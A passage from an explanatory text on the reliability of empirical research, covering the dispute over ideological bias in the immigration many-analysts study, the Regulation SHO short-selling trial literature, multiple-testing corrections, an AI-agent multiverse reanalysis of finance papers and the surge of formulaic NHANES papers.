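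This calculation is partly circular. If only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's own result, so it cannot separate the effect of the decisions from that of anything else about the team. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, many combinations probably had only one team. Only the anti-immigration teams, of which there were nine, used the combinations with the lowest averages. Borjas and Breznau also seem to have picked the five decisions, out of 103 recorded, after seeing that they separated the groups.

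The peer ratings in the table are easier to interpret. Participants rated descriptions of one another's models without knowing the models' results or designers, and they rated those of moderate teams highest. Borjas and Breznau suggest that ideology may lower the quality of research, but also that reviewers may have preferred ordinary models of the kind that tended to confirm the 2014 result. All the reviewers had just reproduced that study, so their ratings may partly reflect how closely a model resembled it.

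### The critique and the reply

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, the sociologists who had reanalysed the red-card data, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), they trace that conclusion to three modelling decisions, most importantly how disciplines were coded.

A control for discipline gives each category of team its own baseline. If a category contains only one team, the baseline fits that team's average exactly, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this happened to four teams with 80 estimates between them, and those estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that the four teams influenced the estimate, the effect of ideology was no longer significant.

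They also object that the controls for discipline create a relationship almost absent from the raw data. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), a post in the newsletter Stats and Society, quotes their argument that such patterns are rare and often indicate a badly specified model unless theory explains them. Borjas and Breznau give general reasons for controlling for discipline but do not say which fields would correspond to A and B in the example above.

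The other two decisions concern the outcome variable and the weights, which both differ from those in the 2022 paper. Auspurg and Brüderl report that the effect also becomes indistinguishable from zero with the 2022 paper's choices. Breznau and colleagues made those choices before anyone had reported an ideology effect, so there is less reason to suspect that the choices were tailored to the result, but they could still be wrong.

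The published figures suggest a problem with the outcome. Mathur and colleagues found 90% of the estimates within 0.037 of zero, whereas Borjas and Breznau put the 10th percentile at −0.071 and the 90th at 0.052, so at least a fifth of their estimates lie outside that range. They interpret −0.071 as a fall of 7.1 percentage points in public support for each one-point rise in the foreign-born share of the population. At that rate, a ten-point rise in that share would eliminate nearly all of the roughly 80% support they report for 2006, so either the units are wrong or the models in the tail are not believable.

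In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a "coding error" false. Whether the coding was an error is partly a matter of wording. In an earlier version of the critique, Auspurg and Brüderl wrote that the four teams' data "were excluded", which they later changed to "effectively excluded". The second wording is more accurate, because the 80 estimates were still in the regression. A category with only one team in it may be a deliberate choice rather than a mistake. But the result is fragile either way if it disappears when four of the 71 teams are allowed to influence it.

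Borjas and Breznau also reply that their paper already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and secondary data, and that the critics offer no new evidence that would require a correction. The paper did call its findings exploratory and warn that there were only nine anti-immigration teams. However, it also called the effect "robust across model specifications", and the critique bears directly on that claim. Critics don't need new data to show that a result depends on a particular way of coding the old data.

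In a preprint version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) note that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found none of them robust. Breznau and Borjas take this as a sign of bias, but it may instead show that people tend to check studies they already doubt. It is fair to ask whether checks by two researchers who share habits and expectations are independent, but the answer would not settle how to code the four teams.

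The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The new rule in economics*, pointed out that the original paper starred results with p-values below 0.10 and that a table in the reply starred those below 0.20. Readers told him that the first practice is common in economics, but he had never seen the second. The main gap of 0.085 is significant at the usual 5% level. When Borjas and Breznau use each team's average position on the attitude scale instead of sorting teams into three groups, the difference between the two ends of the scale is 0.054, with a standard error of 0.029, which is just short of significance at that level.

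There is also some doubt about which result a supporter of immigration would want. One reader of the Stats and Society post noted that some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for the welfare state. Participants' attitudes to immigration were almost unrelated to whether they expected the hypothesis to be true (a correlation of −0.08). This does not rule out bias, since people can want a result they do not expect, and the study did not measure which result participants wanted.

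### Why specifications are not votes

Both sides backed their case with many specifications. Borjas and Breznau ran all 883 combinations of the choices in their own regressions and found a significant effect of ideology, at the 10% level, in 779 of them (88.2%). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found no significant effect in 81. Counting how many specifications found an effect would therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which set was counted.

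The totals differ because each side drew up its own list of models. Borjas and Breznau mostly varied choices such as the measure of ideology and the additional controls, and they included their discipline controls in most of the models. Auspurg and Brüderl designed 81 of their models to avoid the choices they objected to, and their other three were the original model and two close variants.

The specifications are also far from independent, because they all use the same 71 teams. Borjas and Breznau wrote that their total followed "a Bonferroni logic", under which about 10% of models will miss a true effect. The Bonferroni correction sets a stricter threshold when someone runs many tests, but it does not imply that about 10% of models will miss a true effect. The meaning of the 88.2% total depends on how strongly the models' results are correlated.

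A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that ideology has no effect, and write the test statistic of specification j as

zⱼ = √0.9 × u + √0.1 × eⱼ

Here u is the luck of having these particular 71 teams, which all specifications share, and eⱼ is the part that differs between specifications. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and any two specifications have a correlation of 0.9. If the 883 tests were independent, chance would practically never make at least 88.2% of them significant at the 10% level. With a correlation of 0.9, this would happen in about one experiment in thirty, so such a large majority would be about as surprising as a single p-value of 0.03.

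The critics' total is open to the same objection. If ideology had an effect only as large as its standard error, correlated models would tend to give insignificant results together. With the same correlation, at least 81 of the 84 results would be insignificant at the 10% level about half the time. The 81 insignificant results show that the evidence for an ideology effect is weak, but not that the effect is zero.

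Even a perfect correction for correlation would not settle which specifications to include. In November 2025, Auspurg announced a letter on this subject, which she summarised as "Billions of regressions ≠ robustness", and warned that unjustified models can drown out justified ones. Suppose that only one of five ways to code discipline is defensible, and that it shows no effect while the other four do. Combining the five codings with ten harmless variations in other settings gives 50 specifications, 40 of which show an effect. With a thousand harmless variations, the proportion would still be 80% (4,000 of 5,000), because it depends on how many bad codings someone included.

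This is a serious problem for any multiverse analysis that ends in a percentage. The best defence of the method is that it can show which choices matter, but not which are right. In Auspurg and Brüderl's analysis, the effect is significant in the three models that keep the disputed choices and in none of the 81 that avoid them. That pattern is much more useful than the total, because it reduces the dispute to a few questions that a single preferred regression would have hidden, such as whether a team should have a discipline category to itself. Researchers can then argue about those questions on their merits.

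A multiverse can also provide a proper overall test. The analyst randomly shuffles the ideology labels among the teams, reruns every specification, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a total as lopsided as the observed one. Because each run uses the same teams and models, the test accounts for the correlation between specifications. If discipline is related to ideology, the analyst has to shuffle labels within disciplines, and a team that is alone in its category cannot swap labels. The test would therefore not help decide how to code the four teams.

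All these analyses rely on the same teams. An independent check would require new teams, including many more researchers who favour restricting immigration, and the coding of disciplines would have to be fixed before anyone saw the results. The red-card project used different analysts, but it cannot serve as this check because its organisers asked team leaders what they believed about referees, not which answer they would have preferred.

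## One short-selling trial and more than sixty papers

In the football and immigration projects, many teams tested one hypothesis on one dataset. Researchers in finance and accounting often take one good experiment instead and test its effect on hundreds of outcomes. One popular choice is a trial under a rule called Regulation SHO, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, lifted a restriction on short selling for about a thousand companies from 2005 to 2007. More than 60 papers have since reported that this changed how the companies invested, kept their accounts or paid their managers, although early studies found that it had hardly affected investors' bets against them.

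### The trial and its first results

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. To stop short sellers from pushing a falling price down further, US rules known as price tests had restricted their trades since 1938. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, give an example from the New York Stock Exchange. If a share had last sold for $28.05 and the best offer from a buyer was $28.00, a short seller could not accept that offer, because it was below the last sale price, and had to wait for a buyer at $28.05. The Nasdaq exchange had a weaker version of the rule.

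By 2005 the tests were a minor obstacle. On the New York exchange they delayed a short sale by minutes, which matters little to an investor planning to bet against a company for months. The smallest possible price change had fallen from 12.5 cents to one cent, which shortened the wait. Trading platforms that handled about 40% of the volume in Nasdaq shares did not apply the test.

For the trial, the SEC took the Russell 3000, an index of 3,000 large and small US companies, ranked the shares on each exchange by trading volume and picked every third one. After a few exclusions, this left 986 pilot firms, whose shares were exempt from the price tests from May 2005 to July 2007. The remaining firms, just under 2,000, served as controls. The selection was effectively random, so a later difference between the groups should reflect either the exemption or chance.

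The first studies looked at trading. According to *Natural experiments revisited*, a textbook chapter on the trial, the SEC's economists found that short sales made up a larger share of trading when the tests did not apply, but found no significant difference in short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back. Pilot shares on the older exchanges did about 0.24 percentage points worse than control shares on the first day, but returns over the first six months were similar. Two academic studies also found more short selling and no lasting effect on prices. More short sales without more open positions suggest that the extra trades came from professionals who close their positions quickly rather than from investors betting on a company's decline. In July 2007 the SEC abolished the price tests for everyone.

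### Sixty papers on indirect effects

Later researchers asked whether the exemption had changed the companies themselves. They reported that pilot firms cut investment and research spending, managed their reported profits less aggressively, rewrote pay contracts, disclosed more bad news and spent less on workplace safety. Other papers reported effects on outsiders, such as auditors and the analysts who forecast company profits.

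These findings support one another less than they seem to, because they all depend on a single random assignment of firms by the SEC. They do fit together, since if the threat of short sellers makes managers more careful with their accounts, it could plausibly make auditors more careful too. But if the pilot firms happened to include more companies that were about to cut spending, papers on investment, growth and borrowing could all find an "effect" of the trial. The papers also drew on the same few databases of company accounts and share prices, and most assumed without checking that the price tests had been a serious constraint.

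### How could the effects have come about?

Black and colleagues tested the three explanations that the papers gave most often. The simplest is that pessimistic investors took larger short positions once the tests were gone. Black and colleagues compared monthly short interest at 875 pilot and 1,735 control firms from 2003 to 2007. During the trial, short interest rose by 0.04 percentage points more at the pilot firms, with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.31, which is compatible with no effect and rules out a large one. They also found no sign that short sellers had concentrated on a few pilot firms, which an average could hide.

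Another explanation is that share prices fell. Grullon and colleagues (2015) had reported that small pilot firms lost 2.35% relative to small control firms in the days around the SEC's announcement of the list. Black and colleagues found a significant drop in only two of seven samples. Both samples defined small firms by their assets, and small Nasdaq firms accounted for the result, although Nasdaq had the weaker rule. When Black and colleagues defined size by market value or trading volume, the drop was smaller and no longer significant. Nearly all of the days measured also came before the SEC published the list, when traders should not have known which firms were on it.

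The last explanation, managers' fear of short sellers, does not require any change in trading. Black and colleagues could not measure fear directly, so they searched the business press and read the public comments on the SEC's proposal. Of 23 comments from organisations, 20 were favourable, and no company outside the financial industry wrote to object. By comparison, a 1993 proposal on accounting for employee stock options drew more than 700 letters of opposition. The lack of objections makes widespread fear unlikely but does not rule it out. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of the trial that cites a letter to the SEC saying many firms were worried about their share prices.

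The end of the trial provided a further check, because any gap between the groups should have started to close once the SEC extended the exemption to the control firms in July 2007. Since a different set of firms gained the exemption this time, this is the closest anyone has come to replacing the original random draw. Few of the papers looked for a reversal, and those that did often failed to find one. Black and colleagues found no rise in short interest at the control firms in the following months. Pay contracts and investment plans may take years to adjust, so a missing reversal counts most heavily against effects that supposedly appeared soon after the trial began.

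In all four papers that Black and colleagues examined closely, the effects were largest in 2007, and the results would not have been significant without that year. This timing was also odd, because managers who had feared an attack in 2005 had by then seen two years pass without one.

### Four papers under one design

Black and colleagues chose four papers from leading journals. *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) studied discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting judgement and a standard model cannot explain. The accruals fell at pilot firms during the trial and returned to their earlier level afterwards, so this is one of the papers that reported a reversal. Grullon and colleagues found that small pilot firms invested less. Hope and colleagues (2017) found that auditors charged pilot firms about 5% more, a difference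 the researchers attributed to a greater risk of lawsuits. Lin and colleagues (2019) found that the wealth of pilot firms' chief executives became less sensitive to the share price.

Black and colleagues re-estimated each effect in two ways. One was a common design, which they fixed before running any regressions. It compared the change at pilot firms with the change at control firms, using up to 2,115 non-financial firms and the same years and definitions for every outcome. The other imitated each paper's method as closely as they could from its description. In the table, an asterisk marks an estimate significant at the 5% level.

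| Effect on pilot firms | Published | Imitation of the paper's method | Common design | 95% interval, common design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals (% of assets) | −1.0* | −0.2 | +0.3 | −1.3 to +1.9 |
| Investment by small firms (% of assets) | −0.97* | −0.64* | −0.50 | −1.07 to +0.08 |
| Audit fees | +4.9%* | +1.4% | −0.9% | −4.3% to +2.7% |
| Sensitivity of chief executives' wealth to share price | −0.17* | −0.13* | −0.07 | −0.18 to +0.03 |

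None of the four effects is significant under the common design, but only the interval for audit fees excludes the published estimate. For the other three outcomes, the data are too noisy to distinguish the published effect from no effect. The estimates for investment and executives' wealth have the predicted sign and are about half the published size.

The yearly averages are another reason to doubt those two. Small pilot firms already invested less than small control firms in 2000 and 2001, before anyone had planned the trial, and the gap did not close after 2007. The difference in executives' wealth had narrowed by 2004 and then stayed roughly constant, so most of the supposed effect came before the exemption.

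Black and colleagues later received the data and code for the accruals and audit-fee papers and reproduced the published results. The results were therefore not calculation errors, but small changes to the analyses made them insignificant. To measure discretionary accruals, Fang and colleagues subtracted from each firm's accruals those of a similar firm, chosen by the previous year's profitability. When Black and colleagues used the current year's profitability instead, the effect was no longer significant. The pilot firms' own accruals had hardly changed during the trial, and the published effect came from the firms matched to them.

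Black and colleagues also found that the published standard error was too small. Because the SEC had assigned the firms at random, they could shuffle the pilot labels 1,000 times and see how much the estimate varied by chance. It varied about twice as much as the published standard error implied, both in their own sample and in their recreation of the paper's sample.

They also counted significant results across many specifications and found 4 of 142 for accruals and 4 of 78 for audit fees. These counts depend on who chose the specifications, as the totals in the immigration dispute did, and the specifications overlap heavily, so the sensitivity to one matching rule is more informative than either count.

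### The reply and the follow-up

Fang, Huang and Karpoff answered an early version of this critique in 2019 and posted code with further analyses. The textbook chapter reran that code and found that accruals fell by 1.0% of assets at the pilot firms, or by 1.4% when the regression allows each firm its own baseline. The first estimate is significant at the 5% level with two conventional types of standard error, but only at the 10% level when the chapter uses shuffled labels. Fang and colleagues' result therefore holds up fairly well under their own choices of sample and measure. They also said in their reply that the result survived a different treatment of extreme values, which the chapter leaves for its students to check.

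In a follow-up, *The Road to False Positives*, Black, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the re-examination to ten papers from a literature that had grown to over 80. None of the main results survived a simple regression that allowed for each firm's baseline and each year's overall level. When they imitated the papers' own methods, they again found mostly null results. Compared with these imitations, the published papers had much larger effects, much smaller standard errors, or both.

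Black and colleagues conclude that unreported choices by the original teams strongly affected the results. That seems right, but the gaps in the papers do not show why the teams made those choices. Some may have searched for significant results, while others may have cleaned their data reasonably but described the cleaning badly. Black and colleagues may also have misread some descriptions. Random assignment did not prevent the problem, because it determined only which firms received the exemption. Researchers still had to decide which firms to keep, which years to compare and how to measure the outcome.

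### One trial, one family of tests

Even if every team had fixed its specification in advance, hundreds of statistical tests on one trial would have produced false positives. Heath and colleagues count all these tests as one family because each concerns the effects of the same treatment. The regulator has to judge the evidence as a whole, though an author who studies only audit fees may see papers on workplace safety as irrelevant to their own work. The SEC relied largely on studies of the trial when it abolished the price tests.

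Heath and colleagues simulated the problem with real company data and invented treatments. They took 293 outcomes, such as sales, debt and trading volume, from two standard databases of accounts and share prices. In each run they assigned a treatment at random, so it could not have affected any outcome, and then added a real effect to ten of the outcomes. They imitated several kinds of study, including randomised trials and studies of a law that states adopt in different years.

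For the state laws, they report that researchers would make about 25 false discoveries alongside the ten true ones, although the average in their detailed results is 22. For a randomised trial like Regulation SHO, the average is about 15, which is close to 5% of the 283 outcomes with no effect. State laws produce more false discoveries because the usual standard errors are too small for them, so about 8% of the tests on unaffected outcomes are significant. In both cases, more than half of the significant findings would be false, and readers couldn't tell which ones from the individual papers.

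### The Romano–Wolf correction

To reduce false discoveries, Heath and colleagues recommend a method developed by the statisticians Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf. It sets a higher threshold for the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A single test is significant at the 5% level if its t-statistic is above 1.96 in either direction. The correction keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole family at about 5%. It works as follows:

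1. Estimate the treatment's effect on every outcome and calculate the t-statistics.
2. Draw a new sample of firms at random from the original one, allowing repeats and keeping all the years of each firm together. Re-estimate every effect on this sample.
3. Subtract the original estimates from the new ones, so that only noise remains. Divide by the standard errors and record the largest result, ignoring signs.
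4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed.
5. Accept every outcome whose original t-statistic is above the threshold. Remove these outcomes and calculate a new, lower threshold for the rest. Stop when no more outcomes pass.

The method redraws the same firms for every outcome, so it accounts for correlations between outcomes. If two outcomes are nearly identical, they produce large values together, so the second one barely raises the threshold. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests regardless of correlation, so it can be too strict. In these data the difference is small. For twenty outcomes, the Romano–Wolf threshold is 2.98 and the Bonferroni threshold is 3.02.

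Few researchers could rerun every earlier study of an experiment, so Heath and colleagues offer a rule of thumb. A new finding should have a t-statistic of at least 2.5 if there are five earlier findings from the same experiment, and at least 3.0 if there are twenty. After a hundred tests, the threshold is about 3.4. In the simulated trial with ten real effects, the correction reduced the average number of false discoveries from 15.5 to 0.4 but missed about two of the real effects.

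### Which published findings pass?

Heath and colleagues applied these thresholds to two literatures. One concerns business combination laws, which US states adopted at different times to make hostile takeovers harder. Researchers had used the laws to study 114 outcomes, including wages, innovation and board size, and found 73 significant effects. Only 28 passed the corrected thresholds. In the other literature, on Regulation SHO, 219 of 434 outcomes were significant before the correction and 21 after it.

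These counts depend on the order of the tests, because each new result has to pass a higher threshold than the last. Heath and colleagues first ordered the outcomes by publication date. A result with a t-statistic of 2.7 would then pass as the fifth test but fail as the twentieth. They also tried starting with the outcomes closest to the treatment, such as short selling itself. The number of outcomes that passed changed little for the business combination laws (27) but rose to 33 for Regulation SHO.

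The second ordering also checks the mechanism. The takeover laws had no significant effect on takeovers, even without correction. In the short-selling trial, measures of trading activity passed the threshold but measures of open short positions did not, which agrees with the early studies and with Black and colleagues.

Some of the failures are artefacts of poor reporting. Several early papers on Regulation SHO marked significant results with asterisks but gave no t-statistics, so Heath and colleagues entered the lowest value consistent with the asterisks, which was at most 2.58. When Heath and colleagues ordered the tests by date, the threshold started at 3.07 because the first of these papers tested 28 outcomes. These early results therefore could not pass, however strong they actually were.

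Multiple testing also cannot explain the literature on its own. If the trial had no effects and each team ran one valid test per outcome, about 22 of the 434 results would be significant. The actual number is 219, about ten times as many. To produce that many false positives by luck alone, researchers would have needed to run about 4,400 tests and leave most of the insignificant ones unpublished. The alternatives are that some of the effects are real or that many teams tried several specifications and reported the ones that gave significant results. Black and colleagues' results suggest that specification choices played a large part, at least in the papers they examined. The Romano–Wolf correction does not address this, because it uses the published t-statistics unchanged and counts only reported outcomes.

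### An AI reanalysis of thirteen experiments

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (November 2026), Gao and Xiao used AI agents, language models that can read files and write and run code, to re-estimate 324 papers, which would take years by hand. The papers reuse 13 natural experiments, including Regulation SHO and the business combination laws, and Gao and Xiao took one main claim from each paper.

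For each paper, agents rebuilt the data and tried to reproduce the main estimate. One agent then listed the choices that could affect the result, such as which years to include or how to measure the outcome. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them. Another agent rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, discarded the invalid ones and combined the remaining options for the four to eight most important choices. It also had to choose the method of inference before anyone saw the alternative results. The median paper had 192 specifications, and the whole project had 62,409.

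Of the 324 claims, 306 reported an effect in a particular direction. Gao and Xiao counted a main estimate as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and a size close to the published one. The agents reproduced 42% by this standard. On average, 25% of a claim's specifications had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Another 43% had the published sign but were not significant, and about a third had the opposite sign. For nearly a quarter of the claims, no specification gave a significant effect in the published direction.

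The 39 directional claims about Regulation SHO were slightly below average, at 21%. The figure was 7% for the few papers that reported no effect, where a significant result would contradict the paper. The published effects therefore have more support than those null findings, but most of them depend heavily on the choice of specification.

### Does reuse make findings weaker?

Gao and Xiao compared 12 experiments and found no evidence that each additional paper on an experiment makes the literature less reliable. An experiment with ten more papers had an average share of supporting specifications only 0.2 percentage points higher (p = 0.90). But 12 experiments is a small sample, and researchers may prefer to reuse better experiments, which would hide any harm from reuse.

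Within the same experiment, later papers were less robust. For every ten papers that came before, the share of a paper's specifications with the published sign fell by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.013). The share that also reached significance fell by 1.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.14). One possible reason is that the first researchers study the obvious outcomes and leave the far-fetched ones to later researchers. Claims about an experiment's direct effect, which only eight papers made, had support from 65% of specifications, compared with about 25% for claims about remote consequences. The decline remained when Gao and Xiao compared papers whose outcomes were equally remote and whose published results were equally strong. Later authors may therefore also search harder for something new to report, but the study cannot confirm this.

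Even clear evidence that reuse does not harm robustness would not have refuted Heath and colleagues. A multiverse analysis varies the method but uses the same firms, so a claim that rests on an unlucky draw of firms can hold up under every method and still be false. Correcting for multiple tests guards against such luck but not against a convenient choice of specification. A new experiment on the same question would help with both problems, and Heath and colleagues note that its tests would not be added to the set already being corrected for.

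### Can the agents' results be trusted?

When the agents failed to reproduce an estimate, they may have been at fault. They reproduced 15 of the 18 directional claims for which they had found the original data or code, but only 39% of the rest. In most of the failures, their sample differed in size from the published one, so they were often not analysing quite the same firms. These failures also affect the measure of robustness. On average, 41% of specifications supported the claims that the agents reproduced, compared with 14% for the others. The higher figure is probably fairer for a paper whose data the agents rebuilt correctly.

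For 77 papers, the agents could not get all the original data and used substitutes. They reproduced 33% of these papers' directional claims, compared with 45% when they had the right sources. When Gao and Xiao compared papers on the same experiment, substitute data made almost no difference to the share of supporting specifications. When they also held other characteristics constant, papers with substitute data had fewer specifications with the published sign. Substitute data can make a sound claim look fragile, but they can also partly test the claim on new evidence, and Gao and Xiao do not separate these two effects. Even the right databases were 2026 versions, which may differ from those the original researchers used years earlier.

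After the agents' audits, 69 papers still had serious faults on record, although Gao and Xiao judged that only 14 of the 108 faults could change an estimate. The rating agent also sometimes ruled out the method that a paper had used. When Gao and Xiao restored these methods, average support in the affected papers rose only from 23% to 26%, so the exclusions explain little of the low scores.

A harder problem is that all the agents ran on two models from one company, Anthropic, and followed one set of written rules. If those models tend to use strict methods of inference, or handle a widely used database incorrectly, the error affects all 324 papers, and comparing the papers with one another will not reveal it. Gao and Xiao analysed each paper only once, although AI agents often choose different analyses when they repeat a task. They add that the models were probably trained on most of the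 papers, so an agent that reproduced a published estimate may have partly recalled how to obtain it.

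## A US health survey and the surge of single-factor papers

The short-selling papers linked one event to hundreds of outcomes. Researchers who use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) can choose both the factor and the outcome, because the survey records hundreds of facts about each person's diet, blood, habits and illnesses. The number of papers that each link one of these factors to one disease has surged since 2022.

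### Why the survey is easy to mine

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs NHANES to track the health and nutrition of Americans. It aims to recruit about 10,000 new people for each two-year survey and collects data through interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. The 2021–2023 survey has more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data for free without registering a research question, and free software packages extract the variables automatically.

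According to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025), groups can build a matrix of variables and look for significant correlations. Seven hundred variables make about 245,000 pairs, and about 12,000 of those would be significant at the 5% level even if none of the variables were related. Each survey also measures the predictor and the disease at the same time, so a correlation does not show which came first.

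### The growth of a template

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two databases of medical literature for papers with "NHANES" in the title, along with either "association" or "correlation" and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept the 341 papers from January 2014 to 9 October 2024 that reported a significant link between a single predictor and a health condition. There were about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in just over nine months of 2024.

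Most of the papers follow one template. Researchers choose a predictor and a disease, adjust for standard background factors such as age, sex and smoking, and report an odds ratio. Changing the predictor or the disease is enough to produce a new paper. One group submitted two papers at the same time, one linking an index of body shape to calcium deposits in the aorta and the other linking it to cognitive impairment, and two journals accepted them.

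Researchers can also choose which survey years to include. There are 55 ways to choose one or more consecutive surveys from the ten between 1999 and 2018, and each gives a slightly different result. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on an immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood-cell counts, and found that ten used only part of the available data. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data were available for 1999–2020.

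These choices do not prove that anyone searched for a significant result. The pandemic interrupted the 2019–2020 survey, so teams had a good reason to stop in 2018. Among the 341 papers, 28 used 2007–2018 and 23 used 2005–2018, so some teams may have copied a common choice. But few readers will realise that a paper using the first range and a paper using the second share six surveys, and therefore many respondents.

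### How many findings survive a correction?

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, 24 of them from 2023 or 2024. No team had corrected for the other teams' tests. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one family of tests and applied a correction for the false discovery rate, the average proportion of accepted findings that are false. This is a more lenient goal than that of the Romano–Wolf correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive.

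The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the k-th smallest p-value has the threshold

0.05 × k/m

The analyst finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its own threshold and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. A stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, so that the guarantee holds however the tests are correlated. With five tests, the divisor is about 2.28:

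| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

Four of these results are significant without correction. The usual method accepts three and the stricter version two.

Suchak and colleagues used the stricter version, and 13 of the 28 depression findings survived. The usual method would have kept all 28, because its highest threshold is 0.05 and every published p-value was below that. Keeping all 28 would not vindicate the papers, because the list contains only significant results and leaves out the tests that researchers ran but did not publish. Nobody knows how many of those there were, but 13 is a less arbitrary estimate than it looks. The usual method would have kept the same 13 if researchers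 had run anywhere from 100 to 300 tests on depression and only these 28 were significant.

Those 13 results are unlikely to be due to luck, but the correction does not deal with bias or show what causes what. Poor dental health is one of the 13, for example, but depression may lead people to neglect their teeth. Physical activity appears in the list twice, from separate papers, and only one of the results survived the correction.

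### How the papers seem to confirm one another

Papers in this literature report associations between depression and the Mediterranean diet, an inflammatory diet score, vitamin C, plant pigments called anthocyanidins, and vitamin D in the blood. These five associations are weaker evidence that diet affects mood than five independent findings would be, because the papers draw on the same series of surveys and people who eat plenty of fruit and vegetables tend to do well on several of the measures at once. A chance pattern or an unrecorded difference between respondents can therefore produce several of the associations together.

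Suppose two diet scores have a correlation of 0.9 and neither is related to depression. If chance produces a significant positive result for the first score, the second will also give one about 59% of the time in the same sample. In a new sample, the second would give one 2.5% of the time.

Shared bias is harder to detect. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, describe an analysis of the 2015–2018 surveys in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and food security (whether a household can reliably afford enough food). They also found three simpler papers that reported the link and had 30 citations in total, while the more thorough analysis had two. A reader who counted papers or citations would misjudge the balance of evidence.

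Many teams used the same predictor as well as the same outcome. Among papers published from January 2021 to July 2025, Maupin and colleagues found 411 that shared both with at least one other paper and differed only in details such as the survey years or the age range. These papers covered 156 pairs of predictor and outcome, so about 255 repeated an earlier paper. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

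In one year, six papers linked chronic kidney disease to the same score, which measures the balance of oxidants and antioxidants in diet and lifestyle. If all six had used the same respondents, a meta-analysis that treated them as separate studies would understate the standard error by a factor of about 2.4.

### Did AI write the papers?

Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, contributed to the surge. The timing makes this plausible, but they did not measure AI use in any of the 341 papers. The count had already jumped to 33 in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, so something else must have started the rise. Software for extracting the data was already available. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014–2020 had a primary author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021–2024,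 so career incentives there may also have played a part.

The repeated papers fit an AI explanation better, because their number rose sharply after 2022. Maupin and colleagues see no plausible explanation for that surge except paper mills selling similar manuscripts to different customers. This seems too strong, since a successful template is also easy to copy. They concede that they cannot distinguish paper mills from well-meaning researchers who use AI to work outside their field. The number of tests behind a paper matters more for the statistics than who wrote it, and AI reduces the work each test takes.

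### Does a public dataset wear out?

Thompson and colleagues described the general problem in 2020. If researchers correct for all earlier tests on a public dataset, each new test has to meet a stricter threshold, and real effects become harder to detect. They called this "dataset decay". A reviewer objected that other people's earlier tests do not weaken the evidence in the data for a precise, well-founded hypothesis. In response, Thompson and colleagues specified that a dataset decays only if researchers correct for the growing number of tests, and that false positives accumulate if they do not.

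The Benjamini–Hochberg method needs all the p-values at once, but researchers run tests on a public dataset over many years. Thompson and colleagues compared three methods that set a threshold, known as alpha, for each test in turn.

Alpha-spending starts with a total budget of 0.05. In their version, each test uses half of what remains, so the thresholds are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. They never add up to more than 0.05, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%.

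Alpha-investing also starts with a budget, but a significant result adds to it. With half the budget at stake each time, the first threshold is 0.025. The second rises to 0.05 if the first result is significant and falls to about 0.012 if it is not. This method controls the false discovery rate.

Thompson and colleagues introduced alpha-debt, which sets the significance threshold for each new test at 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far, including the new one. The first team uses 0.05, the second 0.025 and the tenth 0.005. Earlier tests keep their original thresholds, so the risk of at least one false positive across all the tests keeps growing, but ever more slowly. After 28 tests the thresholds add up to about 0.20, which is an upper limit on that risk.

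Thompson and colleagues wanted a method that does not discourage researchers from sharing data, keeps the data open to everyone and holds the false-positive rate steady. None of the three does everything:

| Method | Keeps the incentive to share | Keeps access open | Keeps the false-positive rate stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | No | No | Yes |
| Alpha-investing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alpha-debt | Yes | Yes | No |

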